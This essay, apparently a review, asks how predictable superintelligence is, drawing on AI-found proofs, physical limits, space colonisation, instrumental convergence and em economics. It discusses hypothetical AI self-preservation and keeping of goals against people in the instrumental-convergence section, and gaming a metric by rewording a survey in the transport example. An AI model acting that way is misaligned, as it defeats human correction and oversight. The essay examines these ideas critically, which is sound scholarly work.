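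Specialists understood another AI proof much sooner. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s, and its speed is measured by how many times it looks at the string. After *T* looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the string's bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture says that if the value of such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer could then read the most influential bit, then the most influential one remaining, and so on until the other bits hardly matter. For most strings, this would let it estimate the quantum computer's answer without exponentially more looks.

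*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) reports that a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof checker. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then went through the proof and wrote an exposition for other experts. It probably helped that the proof extends methods they already knew. Aaronson, who had predicted the result, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), "*I'm* no longer an expert on my own conjecture!"

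People can also improve on what a model gives them. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes them as saying that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the ideas and then simplify and clarify them, which they could do without having foreseen them.

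Readers sometimes also need a machine's help. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years on a problem that OpenAI's AI solved in October. In messages included in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she calls the paper impossible to read without AI and describes asking Astra to piece together claims scattered across it. In such a case, a Lean certificate guards against a false theorem, but the explanation of a true theorem could still be misleading.

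This evidence only modestly favours Hanson's view that human minds are general enough to follow much cleverer ones. The systems that found these proofs are not superintelligent, and people had posed the questions and designed the language the systems used.

The effects of a result can be easier to foresee than its proof. Mathematicians had already shown that many theorems would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so they knew a proof would establish all of them at once. For example, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The new spanning-tree algorithm will probably not speed up much software, because the best earlier method was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could fit on a real computer.

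But people can also misjudge the effects of a result after they have seen it. After the announcement about quantum computing, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which threatens some of today's encryption.

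### Smooth curves and sudden skills

Developers can estimate one measure of a language model's performance before they pay to train it. They first train the model to predict the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. The loss falls along a smooth curve as they use more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the part of the loss that training can remove by roughly the same proportion. Developers can therefore train a few small models and use the results to estimate the loss of a much larger one.

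Particular skills are much harder to predict. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. The version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, got fewer than a tenth of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about four fifths right.

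Both facts can be true because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. If a skill matters for one word in a million, a model could go from very bad to perfect at it while the loss barely changed.

The way people score a skill can also create a jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of success is then *p*⁵⁰, which is about 0.5% when *p* is 0.90, 8% when it is 0.95, and 61% when it is 0.99. The model improves gradually at each step, but someone who looked only at finished answers would see it become able to do the task fairly suddenly. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps come from such all-or-nothing scoring.

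If that were the whole explanation, forecasters could measure *p* on small models and predict the jump. But they would need to know the steps, and a larger model may solve the problem by a different route with fewer steps. In research mathematics, nobody knows the steps until somebody finds a proof. When OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was not among them and wondered whether it was really so much harder than the problems the AI had solved. A different company announced a proof of the conjecture a month later. Aaronson had also expected that proving the matrix exponent is greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

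These smooth curves are therefore less useful than they look for predicting what AI will do to the world. When Kasparov plays, people can predict what they care about, which is who wins. For a language model, they can predict an average that hardly anyone outside the field cares about, but the abilities that matter in practice are much harder to infer from that average.

### Where the comparison stops

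Chess and mathematics are favourable cases for the weaker side. The rules of chess give each player a goal, allow only three results, and limit the stronger player to legal moves, so an engine can't use money or persuasion to win. Unlike chess players, people and a superintelligence wouldn't start with equal resources. People would begin with nearly all the factories, money and legal authority, which might matter as much as an extra queen in chess, or might not matter for long.

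Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof because they had agreed on the statement beforehand. If a city asked a superintelligent system for a transport plan that would make its residents better off, the council could check that the plan stayed within budget. But it couldn't write down "better off" in Lean, and its members would probably disagree about what to write. Even after ten years, they would have no identical city without the plan to compare with theirs.

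Some parts of society do have clear tests. Engineers can check whether a bridge carries its load, and a trial can show whether a vaccine prevents a disease. There, people could use much of a superhuman system's work without having foreseen it or fully understanding it, much as they now use the Riemann proof. Elsewhere they would have to invent a test, and a cleverer system might pass it in ways they hadn't thought of. For instance, if the council scored the transport plan by residents' reported satisfaction, rewording the survey might raise the score for less money than running more buses.

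## Limits derived from physics and mathematics

People most often exempt the laws of physics from the strong unknowability claim. In 1998, Damien Broderick tentatively exempted "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions in the same collection. He argued that our expectations about the world rest ultimately on evolution, the macroscopic laws of physics and "mortal game theory", and concluded that "None of these principles survive."

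Yudkowsky's example was a basketball in flight. An enormous number of particles interact to trace a curve that a cheap computer could calculate. He thought a superintelligence would find this wasteful, simulate the ball instead, and use the spare matter for computing. In that world basketballs might no longer fly, but the machine simulating them would still obey the laws that govern its own atoms. The two men therefore disagreed less than it seems, because Yudkowsky had limited his claim with the word "macroscopic". His argument also depends on microscopic physics, since a real basketball is wasteful only if its atoms could compute something better.

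On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent. Physics can help answer at least the question about resources.

### Working out what the laws imply

Michael Nielsen objected to what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that technology will eventually do anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to make predictions. Even if technology will eventually do all that the laws allow, he argued, people know rather little about what that includes. Similarly, you can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

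One of his examples dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that nobody can build a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩, so it copies both basic states correctly. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must turn a combination of inputs into the same combination of outputs:

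*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ → *a*|0⟩|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩|1⟩

But two genuine copies would be

(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩) = *a*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *ab*|0⟩|1⟩ + *ab*|1⟩|0⟩ + *b*²|1⟩|1⟩

These can match only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the machine fails on every real combination.

If two people send each other an encryption key as a series of single photons, even a superintelligent eavesdropper can't keep a perfect copy of each photon and pass the original on undisturbed. It could still get the key by other means, such as bribing one of the two people.

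Nielsen's other main example was the rule that no signal can travel faster than light, a less obvious consequence of Einstein's 1905 theory. Observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events came first, but only if light could not have travelled from one event to the other. A faster-than-light signal would connect two such events, so some observers would see it arrive before it left. With a relay on a fast spaceship, you could get the answer to a question before asking it. Nielsen concluded that such signals are very likely impossible, but did not claim that this had been proved beyond doubt.

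He admitted that constraints like these are "arguably not so interesting", and wasn't sure that people could say much about future political or economic institutions.

### Designing what nobody can build yet

Physical laws limit what a superintelligence could do. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed a method for finding the minimum that future technology could do, which he calls exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". An exploratory engineer designs a device using only established physics and checks whether it would work, even if nobody has the tools to make it. If it would, future technology can do at least that much. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) therefore describes the results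 as lower bounds.

Drexler's favourite precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher. By 1903 Tsiolkovsky had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, without any idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system, as a book review on Fourmilab explains. His main tool was the rocket equation:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the change in the rocket's speed, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after burning the fuel. Reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore start about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes, so 88% of its starting mass has to be fuel. This is difficult but possible, and dropping empty tanks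 on the way makes it easier.

The first satellite reached orbit in 1957. Tsiolkovsky could not have predicted from his rocket equation when this would happen, or that rivalry between two superpowers would lead one of them to fund the rocket.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) note a weakness in the method in *Eternity in six hours*. It is much easier to show that a design is compatible with known physics than to show that anyone could plausibly get as far as building it. Bostrom (2009) addresses this weakness in *The Future of Humanity* with the conjecture that, if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, it will eventually provide every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives a shorter version: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law."

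As Bostrom says, the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried. But a superintelligence would make the conjecture more plausible, because a technology too hard for human engineers counts against it only if it is too hard for every later engineer too.

### What the Sun could power

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces some heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The disorder of the memory goes down, so the disorder of its surroundings has to go up by at least as much. At temperature *T*, the least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

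*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A civilisation that captured all of it and computed at room temperature could therefore erase at most

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second

Nobody needs to know how the computers work, or what they are computing, to derive that number.

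A common type of encryption uses 256-bit keys, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If trying each key means erasing one bit, trying them all would take this civilisation about two trillion times the present age of the universe. This rules out trying every key one by one, but not breaking the encryption some other way. A mathematical flaw in the cipher might make most of the search unnecessary. Even without a flaw, a quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of steps, and those steps needn't erase anything.

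The cap also depends on temperature. A computer at 30 K could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy as one at 300 K, but cold objects radiate heat very slowly. A spherical radiator at 300 K would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is to radiate the Sun's entire output. At 30 K its radius would have to be a hundred times larger, which would put it well beyond Neptune. Refrigeration doesn't help, because pumping the heat out takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. The coldest natural place to dump heat today is empty space, at about 2.7 K, which raises the cap to roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures a second. Space will get colder as the universe expands, so a civilisation that waited could erase more bits with the same energy.

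Reversible computing is a bigger loophole. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything. It records its steps, copies out the answer and then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory. Landauer's bound does not limit the number of these reversible steps. In practice, a reversible computer needs extra memory, and it still has to erase something whenever it corrects an error. The 10⁴⁷ figure therefore strictly limits erasures at 300 K with one star's energy, but it is only a rough guide to how much thinking that energy could support.

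### How far anything could have spread

The light-speed calculation has fewer loopholes. If somebody switches on the first superintelligence at time *t*₀, then at a later time *t* nothing it does can have affected anything farther away than

*d* = *c*(*t* − *t*₀)

where *c* is the speed of light. After a century, its influence could extend at most 100 light years, a region with something like 15,000 stars in it. The Milky Way has about 250 billion.

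The speed of light also limits long-run growth. The volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of the time since it began expanding, so that time has to grow by about 26% for the volume to double. After a century of expanding at the speed of light, the next doubling takes 26 years. After a thousand years, it takes 260. More efficient use of the same matter could raise output faster than this for a while, but output could not keep doubling every 55 days, as in the economy that Hanson's growth modes suggest might come next, for even one human lifetime. After 40 years at that rate, every atom in the observable universe would have to produce as much as the whole present world economy.

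### A wave of colonisation

The calculations so far only rule out possibilities. Bostrom, by contrast, predicts a sphere of colonisation growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast assumes that a superintelligence could expand this way and that the superintelligence, or somebody with access to similar technology, would want the extra resources.

Armstrong and Sandberg's paper is mostly about the first premise. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that machines can automate any task. An acorn is already a solar-powered device weighing about a gram that builds a large structure and then more acorns, so they settle on a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including its AI. (They also do the sums for one of 500 tonnes.)

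"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes taking Mercury apart for energy and turning half of it into mirrors and other solar collectors around the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new batch of collectors takes five years to make and put into orbit, and then powers more mining. Under the paper's assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes about 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

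The collectors then power a launch system that fires probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket only to slow down on arrival. The last column shows how long the launches would take if they used all the energy from the collectors.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of probe | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
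| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The conclusion that this requires few resources holds even if some of the numbers are far off. With the 500-tonne machine, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probe design is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. A fusion probe would weigh over a billion tonnes if it had to slow down from 99% of light speed instead of 80%. Hitting even a tiny grain of dust at these speeds could also destroy a probe. The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is *e* raised to the power *dAρ*, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the longest journeys at 99% of light speed, Armstrong and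 Sandberg get 31 probes. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the number would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions. They accept that dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design.

Still, Bostrom's forecast doesn't depend on reaching every galaxy in the table. Slower probes, or shorter hops between nearby stars, would also produce a growing sphere. The case that a superintelligence *could* do this seems strong.

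### The silent sky

If spreading between galaxies is so easy, another civilization might have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found about 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now. Yet nobody has seen any sign of aliens. This puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is the nearest thing to a test of Bostrom's forecast.

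Vinge suggested that alien civilisations pass through their own singularities and become so weird that nobody can interact with them. Bostrom rejected this because he expected even very weird minds to expand. By 1998 Vinge himself thought the Singularity explained the silence from alien civilisations less well than the idea that intelligence tends to destroy itself.

Suppose *N* civilisations have reached the stage where they could send out a wave of expansion that we would have noticed by now, and each had an independent chance *q* of doing so. The chance that we would see no waves is then (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If *N* is 100 and *q* is 10%, that chance is about 0.003%. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence that either *N* or *q* is very small, but we can't tell which. If *N* is zero because intelligent life is extremely rare, we can't infer anything from the absence of waves about what a superintelligence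 built on Earth would do. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) treats both the share of civilisations that expand and their speed as unknowns, and notes that a single actor could start the expansion.

The puzzle remains at lower speeds. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) considers colonisation at a tenth of the speed of light and counts about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way close enough for travellers to arrive within a billion years.

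Very fast expansion could partly explain why we see no alien civilisations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which visibly change every region they take over. Slow ones would appear as large, obvious patches in our sky, which we don't see, so the paper concludes that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand very fast. A wave that starts a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before it got here if it moved at half the speed of light, but for only about ten million years at 99% of light speed. There is also a selection effect, since a species like ours could appear only in a region that nobody had yet taken over.

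The expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty sky doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Armstrong and Sandberg had already written that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it blatantly. Quiet expansion would make the forecast of a wave consistent with an empty sky, but much harder to test.

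*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) mentions the possibility that something stops every civilisation from advancing much beyond humanity's present level. Of the explanations for the silent sky, this one would weaken Bostrom's forecast most. But it would be quite a coincidence for the limit to be just above our present level, and nobody has found a physical law that would put it there. Overall, the silent sky seems to be modest evidence against the forecast and better evidence that civilisations like ours are rare.

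### Proved limits and believed ones

Mathematics provides limits too, but people often treat a limit that everybody believes in as proven. Nielsen did this in 1998 with Succinct Circuit Value, which roughly means working out the output of a gigantic circuit from a short description of it. The proof that this problem can't be solved efficiently covered only ordinary deterministic computers. The same limit for quantum computers was an extremely common belief, but Nielsen wrote that it had been proved for all classical and quantum computers.

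He also complained that computer scientists had settled almost none of the big questions about what computers can do efficiently. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several of them.

One limit concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*-by-*n* table, both are sums of *n*! products. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it quickly even when *n* is large. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. In August, Aaronson wrote excitedly in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* about a new lower bound of only about *n*² log log *n*. Three months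 later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the full conjecture.

So a superintelligence won't find a fast exact formula for the permanent, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. But the proved limit is weaker than it sounds. Aaronson gives Anthropic's bound, the higher of the two, as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)), where the Ω hides an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, the bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about half a million operations, which is fewer than the table has entries. The best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so the theorem doesn't rule out improvements by a superintelligence across almost all of that range.

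The most important limit of this kind, P ≠ NP, is unproven, though nearly all experts believe it. It means that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. If it is false, and there is a practical way to solve such problems quickly, a superintelligence could find many proofs and designs about as easily as people can check them. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP don't settle this. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites the Oxford computer scientist Varun Kanade as saying that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods.

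Matrix multiplication shows how a belief can be wrong, since many experts had expected its exponent to be 2. The ordinary method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached *n*^2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI at the start of October, that the exponent is at most 9/4. Several people soon re-proved this in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

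Three of the researchers had shown that this kind of argument could not improve on an exponent of 9/4, but for a few weeks it remained possible that another kind could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm using exact arithmetic can beat 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows takes about a billion operations, not the hundred million that an exponent of 2 would have allowed, so people had been too optimistic about what future computers could do.

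Most experts were too pessimistic about how efficiently whole numbers can be multiplied. The method taught in schools takes about *n*² steps to multiply two *n*-digit numbers. The best known method had reached *n* log *n*, which they thought was as good as possible, but in October OpenAI published an algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. This happened before there was a superintelligence, so anyone who had listed *n* log *n* as something a superintelligence couldn't beat would already have been wrong.

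### From limits to forecasts

Even a proved limit is little help in predicting what will happen below it. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun's output is about 20 trillion times that. A world that stays as it is and one that turns Mercury into mirrors could both stay within the Landauer cap. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* similarly argues that having a capability doesn't mean anybody will use it in a particular way, or at all. He thinks it is often easier to foresee which capabilities people will eventually have than what they will do with them. But he also counts ruling out even one scenario as a degree of predictability, and physics rules out a great many.

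Known physics may also be wrong or incomplete. Physicists still have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in 1998 that posthumans would still have to obey the laws of the universe. Vinge replied that some apparently immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

Future discoveries may remove some of these limits, but new physics can also add them. Relativity introduced a maximum speed that Newton's laws did not have, and quantum mechanics ruled out perfect copying of unknown quantum states, though classical physics had set no limit on copying. New theories also have to match the old ones wherever experiments have already tested them, so a future theory is more likely to allow exceptions in extreme conditions than to make a perpetual motion machine possible in ordinary ones.

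A more ordinary danger is to apply a correct law to an incomplete list of possibilities. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. He knew that energy is conserved but didn't know about nuclear fusion, and he concluded that the Sun had almost certainly lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. It has done so for about 4.5 billion. He did allow for undiscovered energy sources when he predicted how much longer the Sun would last. The cap of 10⁴⁷ erasures a second has the same weakness, because it assumes that the energy comes from sunlight. A superintelligence that found a faster way to get energy out of the Sun's matter could exceed that cap without breaking Landauer's law.

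## Predictions from goals, competition and institutions

Physical limits are the same whatever anyone wants. To predict what happens within those limits, a forecaster needs a theory of what the most powerful minds want, how they compete, or what rules they live under.

### A few tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom proposed a bold theory that the later world will depend on what superintelligences value. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what superintelligences value. Superintelligences will then have the technology to make the world fit those values. Predicting the later world would therefore require working out what the most influential people will value when superintelligence arrives. Each plausible value defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of that value as possible.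 Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events are on a track toward one of these end states, they continue until they reach it.

He assumed that a superintelligence would keep its deepest values. He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently clever mind to "revolt" and take up a worthier goal, a tendency he considered at most a quirk of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

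If the hypothesis is right, the distant future could be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom later gave the example of a traveller who could be almost anywhere an hour after setting out, but who will predictably have reached the destination after five hours. Still, he thought the best arrangement for pleasure-maximising posthumans might be hard to calculate, and life in it hard to imagine. The same limits would apply to any other track.

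The forecaster might also need to know the creators' values extremely precisely. Suppose two people both value pleasure and beauty. One gives pleasure 51% of the weight and beauty 49%, and the other does the reverse. If twice as much matter always produces twice as much of either, the first person's ideal universe is all pleasure and the second's is all beauty. But if the benefit grows only with the square root of the matter, their ideal universes are nearly the same, with 52% of the matter going to pleasure in one and 48% in the other. Nobody knows which case is closer to what the creators of superintelligence will want, perhaps not even the creators.

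In 1998 Bostrom treated a superintelligence with unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. By his 2014 book he was much more worried about this outcome. If such mistakes are likely, the creators' values are a poor guide to how a superintelligence will behave, and a forecaster has to look for something true of many different goals.

### What most goals might require

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. The argument, with the conclusion Bostrom drew from it two years later, goes roughly as follows:

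1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. For a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps the same goals, gets cleverer, and has better technology and more resources.
3. So many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
4. People could threaten such an agent, and they are made of useful matter. So unless somebody designs its goals carefully, a superintelligence will probably be a catastrophe for them.

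A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if it has more computers, and no more if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. A machine whose goal was to make park benches would have the same reasons to collect energy and protect itself, so you could predict this behavior without knowing which goal the machine had.

The philosopher Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both separate step 2 from step 3. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that getting rich would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. This seems only half right,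 because the chance of failure also depends on the agent's ability.

Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Each possible way the world could go gets a random score for how much Sia likes it. The scores are independent of one another and distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring her more resources.

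With more acts to choose from, or a series of choices, three biases appear:

- Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. An act that might lead to many different worlds has an expected score close to the average, so it is less likely to come out on top. In an example with three acts, the chances that she picks each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- In many decisions she tends to keep her desires. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two outcomes she now prefers. If she changes them, she will get one particular outcome. When all three scores come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.
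- She tends to keep her options open. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of 99 later prizes. There is a 99% chance that she waits.

Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that the biases give Bostrom's fourth step weak support at best. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

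The third bias may support Bostrom's argument more than this suggests. Suppose Sia could choose among nine outcomes if she had plenty of energy, and between two others if she didn't. If her scores for all eleven come from the same distribution, the probability that her favourite requires the energy is 9/11, or 82%. Gallow accepts that more resources can mean more options in particular decisions, but gives a case where risking death brings more options. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. She will probably play. This is a fair counterexample, though few real ways of risking death give survivors extra decisions.

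The assumption of independent scores matters more. It means that knowing how Sia scores one world doesn't help us predict how she scores a world that differs only by one extra paperclip. The π machine's scores aren't independent, because it scores a world higher the more digits it gets. The scores of a system trained for a task probably wouldn't be independent either. Knowing more about the goal can also weaken the forecast. In another of Gallow's examples, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

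Other philosophers have mostly added doubts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as states seek power without destroying every rival. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support the dangerous kind of convergence.

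Still, the strong unknowability claim is hard to defend even on Gallow's assumptions, because under them someone who knows nothing about what an agent wants can assign probabilities of 67% and 82%.

### An economy of copies

Bostrom thought economic rationality could be used to forecast how competing agents would behave. The most detailed attempt to do this is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses standard social and physical science to describe a society of brain emulations, or ems. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that engineers could build an em by modelling how each type of brain cell processes signals, without understanding how the whole brain thinks. Ems would therefore inherit roughly the same desires as people, so economists could reason about them much as they reason about people.

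The forecast depends on ems arriving before other AI that could do the same work, and on computers being able to copy them cheaply. The book's argument about wages, which Econlib quotes, also assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems haven't organised to avoid competing.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage is the cost of the computer hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs £1 an hour and training an engineer costs £200,000. A single engineer who works 80,000 hours has to earn back £2.50 an hour for the training. If a thousand copies share that cost, each has to earn back only a quarter of a penny an hour. If one em asked for £3 an hour, an employer could run another for little more than £1.

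This is Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The theory has long failed to predict human wages, but raising a new human worker takes about twenty years. Minimum-wage laws could keep wages up, as Hanson agreed, though employers could move the work to places without such laws.

Employers who can copy their best worker have little reason to copy anyone else. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the em population to descend from no more than about a thousand people, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies in each clan. He also expects ems to crowd into a few dense, hot cities. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would wait what feels like at least 20 seconds for a reply from a colleague 3,000 kilometres away. Ems who work together therefore need their computers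 close together, and tightly packed computers produce a lot of heat.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticised Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* for drawing conclusions about ems from how people typically behave. In Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. This is a strong objection because it uses Hanson's own assumption that employers choose very few people to copy. Another Econlib (2016) post complains that Hanson should have defended his foundations more carefully against the alternatives. Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* adds that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans, when a writer truly unsure whether ems are as human as we are would have given biological humans about half.

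The assumption that brain emulation would come first also looks less plausible now. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that aren't copies of anyone's brain now write much of the world's software. Hanson's wage formula would still apply to any workers that employers can copy cheaply, as long as nobody stops those workers from competing. His conclusions about how they would live depend much more on their having human minds.

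### After full automation

Economists have recently modelled the same problem without ems. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers could do any kind of economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. The amount done of any kind of work is then

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

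where *L* is the work that people do, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. He shows that computers end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds that people are relatively good at. Human labour is limited, so if people alone did some bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything the machines produced.

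In Restrepo's model, once computers can do the same work as people, an hour of human work is worth the computing power it saves. If that computing power could produce £40 worth of goods elsewhere, the wage is £40, and it stays there however large the economy gets. Wages are on average higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would then supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

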